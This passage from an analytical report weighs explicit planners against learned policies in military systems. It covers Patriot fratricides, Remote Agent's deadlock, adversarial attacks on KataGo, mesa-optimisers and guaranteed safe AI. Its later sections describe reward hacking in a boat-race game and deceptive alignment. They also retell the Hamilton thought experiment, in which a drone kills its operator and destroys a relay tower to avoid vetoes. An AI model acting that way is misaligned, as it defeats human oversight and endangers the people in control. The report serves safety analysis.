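| Rovers (45) | 31 | 14 | 16 |
| Spanner (45) | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Childsnack (45) | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| All eight areas (360) | 234 | 205 | 245 |

The explicit planner stayed ahead of the language models in Transport and Rovers, the logistics and resource tasks most like those DART handled. The planner also ran on a single processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with random letters, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, but GPT-5 fell to 152.

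These tests accepted any valid plan and didn't cover numerical quantities or timing, so they would exclude both the truck example and DART's arrival dates. Newer models probably do better, but a higher score on the same tasks wouldn't show that a model can manage fuel.

Combining a language model with formal planning helps some models much more than others. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), this approach raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate on a set of planning tests from 77% to 92%, while Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% with or without it. As models improve, the case for keeping an explicit component rests less on performance and more on assurance. Even at a 97% success rate, staff need a way to identify the three plans in every hundred that fail.

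### Advice in the Iran war

In the 2026 war with Iran, Transcom put data specialists beside the staff in its operations centre. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that the specialists built about 33 apps in two weeks and had to deliver a first version of each within 24 hours. One app picked out diplomatic cables about matters such as overflight restrictions. Another took about 15 seconds to summarise the previous day's movements and late deliveries, which had previously occupied four or five people for hours. The 24-hour deadline left little time for independent testing, although the staff could report faults as they used the apps.

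Transcom's commander, General Randall Reed, has warned that enemies could manipulate algorithms and cause "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026) reports that he also wants to replace predictable routes with randomised ones. An explicit planner that always picks the cheapest route is easy to test, but an enemy can predict its choices.

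The specialists built their apps in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military data platform, which also identifies potential targets. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Language models have reached headquarters much faster than learned policies have reached unsupervised combat aircraft. This fits the hypothesis that assurance rules slow the adoption of learned systems, but it also fits the computing explanation, since headquarters can use data centres.

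Software that recommends targets usually falls outside Directive 3000.09 because a person makes the selection. The Pentagon's AI testing manual also excludes generative AI. The software can still influence the selection by determining which targets staff see. If it ranks 5,000 possible targets and staff review the top 200, nobody considers the other 4,800. Staff can reject bad targets among the 200 but can't easily tell whether the software left out a better one.

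Speed also limits the time for review. Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the war's first 24 hours. One team reviewing all of them in that time would have had 86 seconds for each, and ten teams splitting the work would have had about 14 minutes. The actual review time could have been longer, since staff may have approved many of the targets before the war.

Early in the war, the US mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data (NOTUS). It is unclear whether a language model played any part. A plan checker using the same data would have approved the strike if the aircraft had enough fuel and the right weapon. To catch the error, a reviewer would have needed a separate source, such as a recent image.

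### What human reviewers miss

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was usually right. They missed events that the aid failed to report and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

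Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not reliably prevent it. Most of these experiments had people monitor instruments, so the effect may be larger or smaller for officers reviewing a written plan over several hours.

COA-GPT can't fill this gap, because its human feedback consisted of the same two instructions for every plan. A better test would insert known errors into realistic plans, such as a missing fuel reserve or an outdated target, and count how many the staff find with and without the software. Some errors should contradict the plan and others should be supported by its data, since reviewers will probably find the second kind much harder to catch.

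Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, says AI has had real success in target recognition but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*).

### The reliability dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, during its contract dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded about control and largely did not address reliability. It said it didn't want weapons that operated without human involvement, but insisted on being free to use the company's models for all lawful purposes.

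A defence official later told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". That establishes who is responsible for a mistake, but not how often the models make one or how often the operator would notice.

The incident reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would require could supply some of that evidence. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also require the systems it covers to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A language model's written reasons would be a weak record of that logic, because they may not reflect how the model reached its recommendation.

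## Remote Agent, Patriot and Go programs: failures of explicit rules and search

The preference for explicit software assumes that people can depend on software they can read. The counterexamples in the ACAS X table and the autopilot fault behind the YFQ-42A crash are reasons to doubt this. NASA's Remote Agent is another useful case because engineers formally verified part of it before it flew.

### A deadlock on Deep Space 1

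Remote Agent, which had no learned policy, controlled the space probe Deep Space 1 for short periods in May 1999. Its planner turned mission goals into a schedule of tasks, its executive carried them out, and a third component diagnosed faults and suggested recoveries.

The executive ran many tasks at once. One task might try to switch a camera on while another tried to switch it off, so each task first had to lock whatever it needed in a shared table. In April and May 1997, a team at NASA's Ames Research Center checked this part of the software with SPIN, a model checker (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*). SPIN explores every order in which the steps of concurrent tasks can happen and reports any order that violates a stated property. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. An ordinary test runs only one of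 these orders, and the tester usually can't choose which.

The team took 12 person-weeks to reduce about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. They then checked whether tasks always release their locks before ending, and whether tasks stop if something they depend on fails. They found five errors. One could leave a lock in place, three could leave a task running after such a failure, and one only wasted time. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found these errors.

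One of the errors was in a monitoring task that slept until something changed. Before sleeping, it checked whether any changes had arrived while it was working. If a change arrived between this check and the sleep, the task missed it. The team suggested making the check and the sleep a single step that no other task could interrupt.

Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of 17 May 1999. About 20 hours later, with 70% of its objectives complete, the executive stopped. Two tasks were each waiting for the other:

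| Step | Task A | Task B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Checks for a new signal from B and finds none | |
| 2 | | Signals A |
| 3 | Goes to sleep until B signals again | |
| 4 | | Goes to sleep until A signals |

This was the same mistake that SPIN had exposed two years earlier. Programmers had repeated it in code they wrote after the 1997 check ended, and nobody had run a model checker on the new code.

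The deadlock had never occurred in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground. By the 3/n bound, 300 hours without a failure show only that failures happen less than about once every 100 hours. A system that failed at that rate would have an 18% chance of failing in its first 20 hours. The failure was therefore compatible with the test record even if the ground tests were representative. Havelund and colleagues note that testers had not anticipated the timing conditions in flight.

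Remote Agent was an experiment, so it did not have to meet the testing standards for ordinary flight software. Stricter testing might have caught the deadlock, but more hours of the same tests could easily have missed it. The planner worked, and the fault was in the code that carried out its plans. Any autonomous system needs some form of that code, whether a planner or a learned policy chooses its actions.

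### Patriot's written rules

Patriot, a US Army air-defence system, uses hand-written rules to classify what its radar detects. On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired and killed both airmen.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the software had applied its criteria and the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq. They fitted a friendly aircraft following the published procedure for returning to base.

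The aircraft's identification equipment should still have prevented the attack. An "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system sends a radio query, and friendly aircraft reply automatically. The Tornado didn't reply to the encrypted query, probably because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the Patriot battery, whose communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, had not loaded them.

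The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, which encouraged something close to the automation bias described earlier. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of their skills in tracking aircraft had weakened.

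In April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriot had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other, which must have been the F/A-18, as a ballistic missile.

The board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and almost certainly stopped at least eight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same month, so two mistaken attacks is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 sorties. Yet 2 of the 11 targets in these engagements, or 18%, were friendly. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a large share of attacks can be mistaken even if the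 rule for identifying targets is rarely wrong.

To have a 95% chance of seeing one such error, testers would have needed about 60,000 representative sorties, more than coalition aircraft flew in the war. Because the criteria were written down, testers could have looked for such errors with much less work by taking the published return procedure, assuming that the IFF had failed, and checking whether the software would classify the aircraft as a missile. It is unclear whether anyone tried this.

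The Defense Science Board reported that the encrypted IFF system had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it properly.

The investigations emphasised different causes. US Central Command blamed the failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight sets of contributory factors, including Patriot's criteria and training. The Defense Science Board criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks better than skies full of friendly aircraft. These accounts are compatible, since an IFF reply would have prevented the attack on the Tornado and a short delay probably would have too.

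By May 2004, Britain was introducing an IFF check after every take-off and modifying the Tornado so that every kind of IFF failure would trigger a warning. These changes made British aircraft safer without altering Patriot's rules. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF, setting up safe return corridors and giving Patriot operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It is unclear how many of these recommendations the US Army adopted.

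### The optimiser's curse

Planners have another weakness, which comes from search itself. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are in fact equally good. Each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores are right on average, but the planner picks the highest one, which belongs to the plan with the most flattering error. For n plans, the average size of that error is

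E(n) = ∫ x × n × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ(x) is the probability density of an error of size x, and Φ(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x. The formula averages x over the cases in which one of the n errors equals x and the other n − 1 are smaller.

| Plans compared | Average overrating of the chosen plan |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

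*Optimizer's curse* takes the standard illustration, the case of three plans, from the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. If the scores were flight times with a typical error of 20 seconds, the route with the shortest predicted time among 1,000 equally fast routes would take about 65 seconds longer than predicted.

Search is still worthwhile when some plans really are better. If the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,000 scores is about 4.6 above average. On average, half of that difference is error, so choosing the plan with the best score gains about 2.3 over a random choice, not the predicted 4.6.

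This matters most when a planner has to keep a safety margin. Suppose it looks for the fastest route that stays at least 500 metres from another aircraft. The fastest routes often pass close to the limit, so the chosen one may qualify only because the planner overestimated the distance. Testers who check the distance formula on randomly chosen routes could find no bias. They need to compare predicted and actual distances for the routes the planner chooses.

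Engineers can correct for the curse by moving each score towards the average, and moving unreliable scores further. In the last example, they would halve each score's distance from the average. This removes the bias from the predictions, but it changes which plan scores highest only if some scores are less reliable than others. Engineers also need to know how large the errors are to make the correction.

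The 3.24 figure is often too pessimistic because real plans share many errors. A wrong wind forecast may affect every route in much the same way, without changing their order. If three-quarters of the error variance is common to all 1,000 plans, the average overrating falls to about 1.6. Careful analysts can get such calculations wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007) had to correct some of their published figures for the effect because of an error in their simulation model.

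### A superhuman player with a blind spot

The optimiser's curse occurs even without an opponent, but in war an enemy can also deliberately look for situations in which a planner's scores are wrong. Researchers have studied this in detail with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human.

KataGo searches ahead using the exact rules of Go, guided by a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from each position. Each "visit" usually adds one position to the search, and KataGo concentrates its visits on the moves that look most promising. About 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

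Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters. It learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surround and capture it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture. Human amateurs can beat this attacker because it plays badly apart from the trick. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

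Researchers then tried three defences. KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the other two in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, and separately replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer. The table shows the results against ring attacks. Its figure for the December 2023 network comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research.

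| Network | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, no defence | Original | None | 100% |
| 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | Original | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022, no defence | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, ring positions added | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more ring training | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
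| December 2023, more ring training | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, more ring training | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helps only a little. Increasing it from 4,096 to 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as many, makes a single move take over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, and the attacker still won 36 of 50 games. Search probably helps so little because the network makes a similar mistake in most positions that contain the ring, so averaging thousands of its estimates doesn't cancel the error.

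Search works much better against some attackers. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against the defender from the nine-round experiment, using less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defender. The attacker won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits and 4% when the defender used 4,096.

Each defence worked well against attacks the network had already encountered. After the first few months of ring training, the original attacker lost all 50 games against KataGo at just 32 visits. But retrained attackers kept finding new kinds of ring. KataGo's developer explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that rings are rare when the program plays itself and come in an enormous number of variations. The network therefore gets too few examples to learn them well, and each attacker only has to find one variation that it misjudges.

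*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that mixes transformer layers with conventional ones. From positions in which a ring had already begun to form, the original attacker beat it 24% of the time, compared with 70% for a conventional network. The paper didn't test it against a newly trained attacker, the test that earlier defences failed. KataGo switched its main training run to transformer networks in August 2026. It is unclear how well these resist a retrained attacker.

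Search guided by a network can miss the best move even when no opponent targets its weaknesses. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested the same general method on Connect Four and Chomp, two games for which researchers can compute perfect play. The programs became strong but did not routinely play perfectly.

All these results concern search with a learned evaluation, so they don't show that a planner with a hand-written scoring formula would have equally bad blind spots.

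### Locating and repairing faults

People who favour explicit systems can accept all this and still argue that engineers can find and repair faults in readable software. The YFQ-42A's return to flight after about six weeks supports that argument.

Remote Agent supports the claim about locating faults. Its engineers found the cause of the deadlock on the day they noticed it. A separate group at Ames, which had the code but didn't know where the error was, reproduced it with a model checker over a weekend. The engineers wrote a patch, but mission managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it hadn't been tested enough and the fault was very unlikely to recur. Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives that Friday with the faulty code still in place. Finding the same mistake in 1997 hadn't prevented it from recurring elsewhere, so the project needed to check all new code as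 well as fix each error.

Investigators could identify the Patriot criteria that the Tornado had met, which would have been much harder with a network trained to recognise missiles. It was still hard to choose better criteria, even though changing them would have been easy. Narrower criteria would spare more friendly aircraft but might exclude a missile that nobody knew Iraq had. Giving operators more control would slow the response during a heavy attack. The IFF problem also shows that an organisation can leave a known fault unrepaired.

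KataGo allows the most direct comparison, because researchers found two weaknesses in the same program. Before the ring attack, Wang and colleagues had trained an attacker that tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that limited when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. The patched version won 46% of games against the unpatched one, so the rule weakened KataGo only slightly.

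*Adversarial policies in Go* points out that the researchers could not patch the ring weakness by hand. They could describe it in plain words, and even linked it to a few channels in one layer of the network, but they still didn't know how to change the parameters. This favours explicit software, but the ring weakness was also harder to repair than the passing weakness. A rule about passing is short, whereas a rule that judges every possible ring correctly would be very hard to write. Engineers who built a planner's scoring formula by hand would face the same difficulty wherever they couldn't state the right answer.

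The ability to repair a fault is also less useful in systems whose failures can kill people. Deep Space 1's controllers could switch Remote Agent off with a single command, and its failure delayed an experiment by three days. The 2003 investigations of Patriot began after three airmen had died.

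## Whether learned policies plan and pursue goals

An explicit planner has an objective because its engineers wrote one. A learned policy has no hand-written objective in its parameters, but training may still produce a network that looks ahead and chooses actions for their expected results. If that happens often, choosing explicit planners for the sake of testing has more effect on how easily people can identify a system's goals than on whether it has goals.

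### Goals seen from outside and from inside

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. In their example, a block of cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese counts as +1 and missing it as −1. A mouse that pursues the cheese with reliability β would move towards it with probability

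p = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and p approaches 1 as β grows. The measure finds the β that best predicts the mouse's actual moves, then compares those predictions with a coin toss. It scores predictions by the average logarithm of the probability they gave to each move. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is p = 0.8, and the score is

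0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

| Mouse's behaviour | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Moves at random | 0 |
| Moves towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Always moves towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Always moves away from the cheese | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the top score because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

This measure depends only on behaviour, so a planner and a network that copies its choices perfectly get the same score. The score also depends on which goals testers check for. A policy could pursue a goal they never thought of and score low, while any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking the actions it takes. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. MacDermott's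 team claims only that the score measures the evidence for a goal, which could still help a tester who suspects a particular one.

Failure may also reflect a lack of ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how fully language models use their abilities when a larger task requires them. Most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed.

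*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines goals by what happens inside a system. It calls a system an optimiser if the system searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well under an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. If training produces a network that runs such a search itself, the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser. The network's objective may differ from the one used in training.

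A system can meet one definition without meeting the other. A few lines of hand-written code that always turn an aircraft away from traffic could score high on the behavioural measure without doing any search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

### A route planner's small world

The aircraft planner that scores 729 sequences of turns and the planners on the Navy's drone boats fit the second definition exactly. ACAS X is a borderline case because its search is finished before take-off.

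None of these planners has the wide-ranging aims that concern safety researchers. They usually worry that a capable system could resist shutdown, deceive its operators or acquire resources, because these steps help with almost any objective. The aircraft planner would arrive late if an operator recalled it, so cutting the radio link could in principle improve its score. But cutting the link isn't among the 729 sequences, and running the planner on a faster computer wouldn't add it.

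What a planner can represent therefore matters more than whether it searches. A campaign planner whose options include attacks on communications, and whose model includes the people who can change its orders, would be much closer to the worrying case. So would a language model that can send messages and run code.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play by trial and error. They gave it no model of the rules and no search program, though its design let it process each board several times before moving. It solved 99% of unseen levels, compared with 84% for a design with built-in simulation. It also solved more levels when given extra time before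 the first move, as one would expect of a planner. But a large collection of habits might produce the same results.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network of this design using probes, which are simple formulas trained to read one fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The predictions were far better than those of probes given only the board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route turned out to be blocked, the network often replaced it with another. The routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the player wait.

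A probe can read information that a network never uses, so Bush's team also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and point towards the long one. An edit succeeded if the player then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they made random changes of similar size.

| Layer edited | Player's route: edit | Player's route: random change | Box's route: edit | Box's route: random change |
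| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes worked about 30% of the time in most of these tests, so simply disturbing the network may account for part of the effect. The rest of the effect is good evidence that the network acts on the plans the probes detect.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on harder, standard levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Their edits redirected a box as intended in 49% of cases, or 83% when they tried all three other directions and counted success in any one. When they stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan.

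The researchers also explained why the player sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. The decoded plan grows by about 2.0 squares per step during these circles, compared with 1.4 at other times. When the researchers forced the player to wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. Training had apparently taught the player to circle to gain time for planning.

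The 2024 study found no mechanism for comparing several complete plans and choosing the best, but reported this negative result with low confidence. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, worked out much of the planning method. The network's memory is divided into channels, some of which store routes, such as the squares from which a box will move right. Some of the network's weights extend each route a square at a time. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a blocked route and erase it, and where two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Erasing the stored contents of 37 randomly chosen route channels cut the success rate by 41%, while erasing the 37 channels that don't store routes cut it by 11%. Strengthening the route-extending weights by 40% let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had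 trained only on 10-by-10 ones.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers which act in an environment exist. Whether they are right depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented". The strength of a stored route is somewhat like a score, but it doesn't include the penalty for each step. The network usually takes short routes because they reach the target first as they grow, and the researchers exploited this to make it take a longer one. If route strength counts as an objective, it differs slightly, though harmlessly, from the training reward. It is also as narrow as the route planner's objective, since it concerns only boxes and squares.

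### Look-ahead in chess and language models

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that, like KataGo, combines a network with a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network with the search switched off, so that it picked each move in one pass. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't.

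The researchers replaced the network's activity at one square with activity from a slightly altered position. The important square was the destination of the player's second move, after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activity there reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square that differed between the two positions, would on average have lowered it only to 37%. A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

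These puzzles were chosen because they require look-ahead, so they don't show that Leela plans in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the amount of look-ahead varies greatly between positions. The network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

A network doesn't always act on its internal look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the winning move but its final output was a different, usually quieter, move. A tester who found the winning move in those layers and expected Leela to play it would have been wrong on all of these puzzles. In 97% of them, Leela's own estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move. When the researchers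 counteracted the later layers' preference for safe play, Leela solved 72% of the puzzles.

In language models, too, researchers have found plans that are readable but unused. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested models from three families on completing rhyming couplets. In the largest models of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, before the second line began. Replacing that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in one model, Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in all the others, because they still relied on the last word of the first line.

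*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model, GPT-OSS-20B, on navigating a grid. Probes recovered a rough map and plans several steps long. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. After the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. The model evidently pursued the goal it was given but also had something like a habit of collecting keys.

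### A coin, a boat and a drone

A policy can be competent and still pursue the wrong goal. CoinRun is a video game where the player dodges monsters to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained policies on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the policies often ran past it to the end of the level. The reward was correct, since it came only from the coin, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training. A planner given the objective of reaching the coin would go wherever its sensors located the coin.

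More varied training can fix this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, found that a policy trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another fix, in which the policy keeps learning in the new levels without seeing any reward, but a military tester would then have to assess a system that changes in use. To vary the training in the right way, someone must suspect the coincidence before training ends. For example, if every radar in a simulator stands on a hilltop, a policy trained to attack radars may learn to attack hilltops, and tests in the same simulator won't reveal the error.

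In other cases, the reward itself is wrong. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a policy trained to maximise the score in a boat-racing game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The policy circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire and crashed into others, but scored about 20% more than human players. An explicit planner that maximised the same score and looked far enough ahead would also have circled in the lagoon.

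There is no general way to make an imperfect reward safe to maximise. A reward is "hackable" if some change in policy raises it while lowering the reward the designers really want. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Skalse and colleagues proved that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose partly at random, a reward that ranks policies differently from the intended one is always hackable unless one of the two is constant. Restricting the available policies can help, which is another argument for hard limits on what a system may do.

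The best-known military example of a wrong objective is a thought experiment. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator because the operator sometimes vetoed an attack. After losing points for that, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders. Hamilton later said he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

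The story is therefore not evidence of how any real system behaves, but it is a useful test of the two designs. An explicit planner could attack the operator or the tower only if its model included that target, its options included attacking it, and its model predicted that the attack would prevent the veto. A tester could check for all three. Training could produce a learned policy that did the same only if the simulator contained the same possibilities, and testers could inspect the simulator. Inspecting the simulator wouldn't be enough for a language model, which could learn what communications towers do from ordinary text.

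### Reading and changing an objective

The safety argument for explicit planners is that people can read the objective, change it (steerability in NSPM-11's sense) and put limits on it. Engineers can also remove classes of action from the search, and verifying that removal is easier than showing that a network will never choose those actions.

However, a planner maximises whatever formula it has, even where the formula is wrong. More computing power also helps it find plans that score well because of the errors, as with the optimiser's curse. Being able to read the formula helps only if someone notices what is missing from it.

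An objective that is easy to correct is also easy to misuse. An intruder who can edit a planner's files might swap its lists of friendly and hostile vehicles by changing one line, and a commander could widen the target list just as quickly. Making either change to a small learned policy would usually require retraining. Language models lack this protection, because anyone who can write their instructions can give them a new task.

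The corresponding argument for learned policies is that many may be collections of habits, with no objective that could lead to an unexpected strategy. This is plausible for the small ACAS Xu networks, but small networks can still plan. The Sokoban network planned with about 1.3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Habits can also be unsafe, as with the policy that runs past coins.

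The main argument against learned policies is that people have to infer the policies' aims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Several groups needed years to explain one small Sokoban network. Behavioural tests can't establish a policy's aims, because two different objectives may produce the same behaviour in every situation that testers try.

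A more capable model might hide that its objective differs from the one its trainers want. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses the term "deceptive alignment" for a model that has its own objective, understands that it is in training, and behaves as its trainers want so that they don't change that objective. A collision avoidance network can't do this, since its inputs contain nothing about trainers or tests. Large language models are trained on text about both, so the possibility matters more for headquarters software and for any future combat system built on such models.

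Some designs let a planner reject bad goals proposed by a learned component. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that generate their own goals and use a separate estimator to judge whether those goals are reachable. This can remove some of the bad goals that poor generalisation produces. But the estimator is also learned, and a harmful goal may be reachable.

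### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed applying the logic of formal verification to AI much more widely in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The system itself may be a learned policy, but people must be able to trust the world model, the specification and the verifier.

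The monitors on aircraft already do this on a small scale. In the two-aircraft example, the specification is a separation of 500 metres. The world model is the difficult part, because the other pilot may turn. Dalrymple's team therefore wants models to be conservative, covering more possible futures than will occur.

The region that an uncrewed aircraft must avoid grows quickly with the length of time for which it must guarantee separation from another aircraft. Suppose the other aircraft flies at 100 metres per second and can turn by 3 degrees per second. After ten seconds it could be up to 260 metres to either side of its straight path, and after a minute up to 4.9 kilometres. To guarantee separation for the full minute, the uncrewed aircraft would have to avoid a region nearly ten kilometres wide. Engineers can shorten the period that the guarantee must cover if the aircraft always has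 a safe escape manoeuvre, as Auto GCAS does. There is no equally simple way to bound what a crowd, an enemy commander or a financial market might do.

Critics focus on this gap between the model and the world. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that itself uses formal methods, warns that "the guarantees are only as good as the model". In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that the most serious threats from AI involve physical and social systems too complex to model well enough for a proof.

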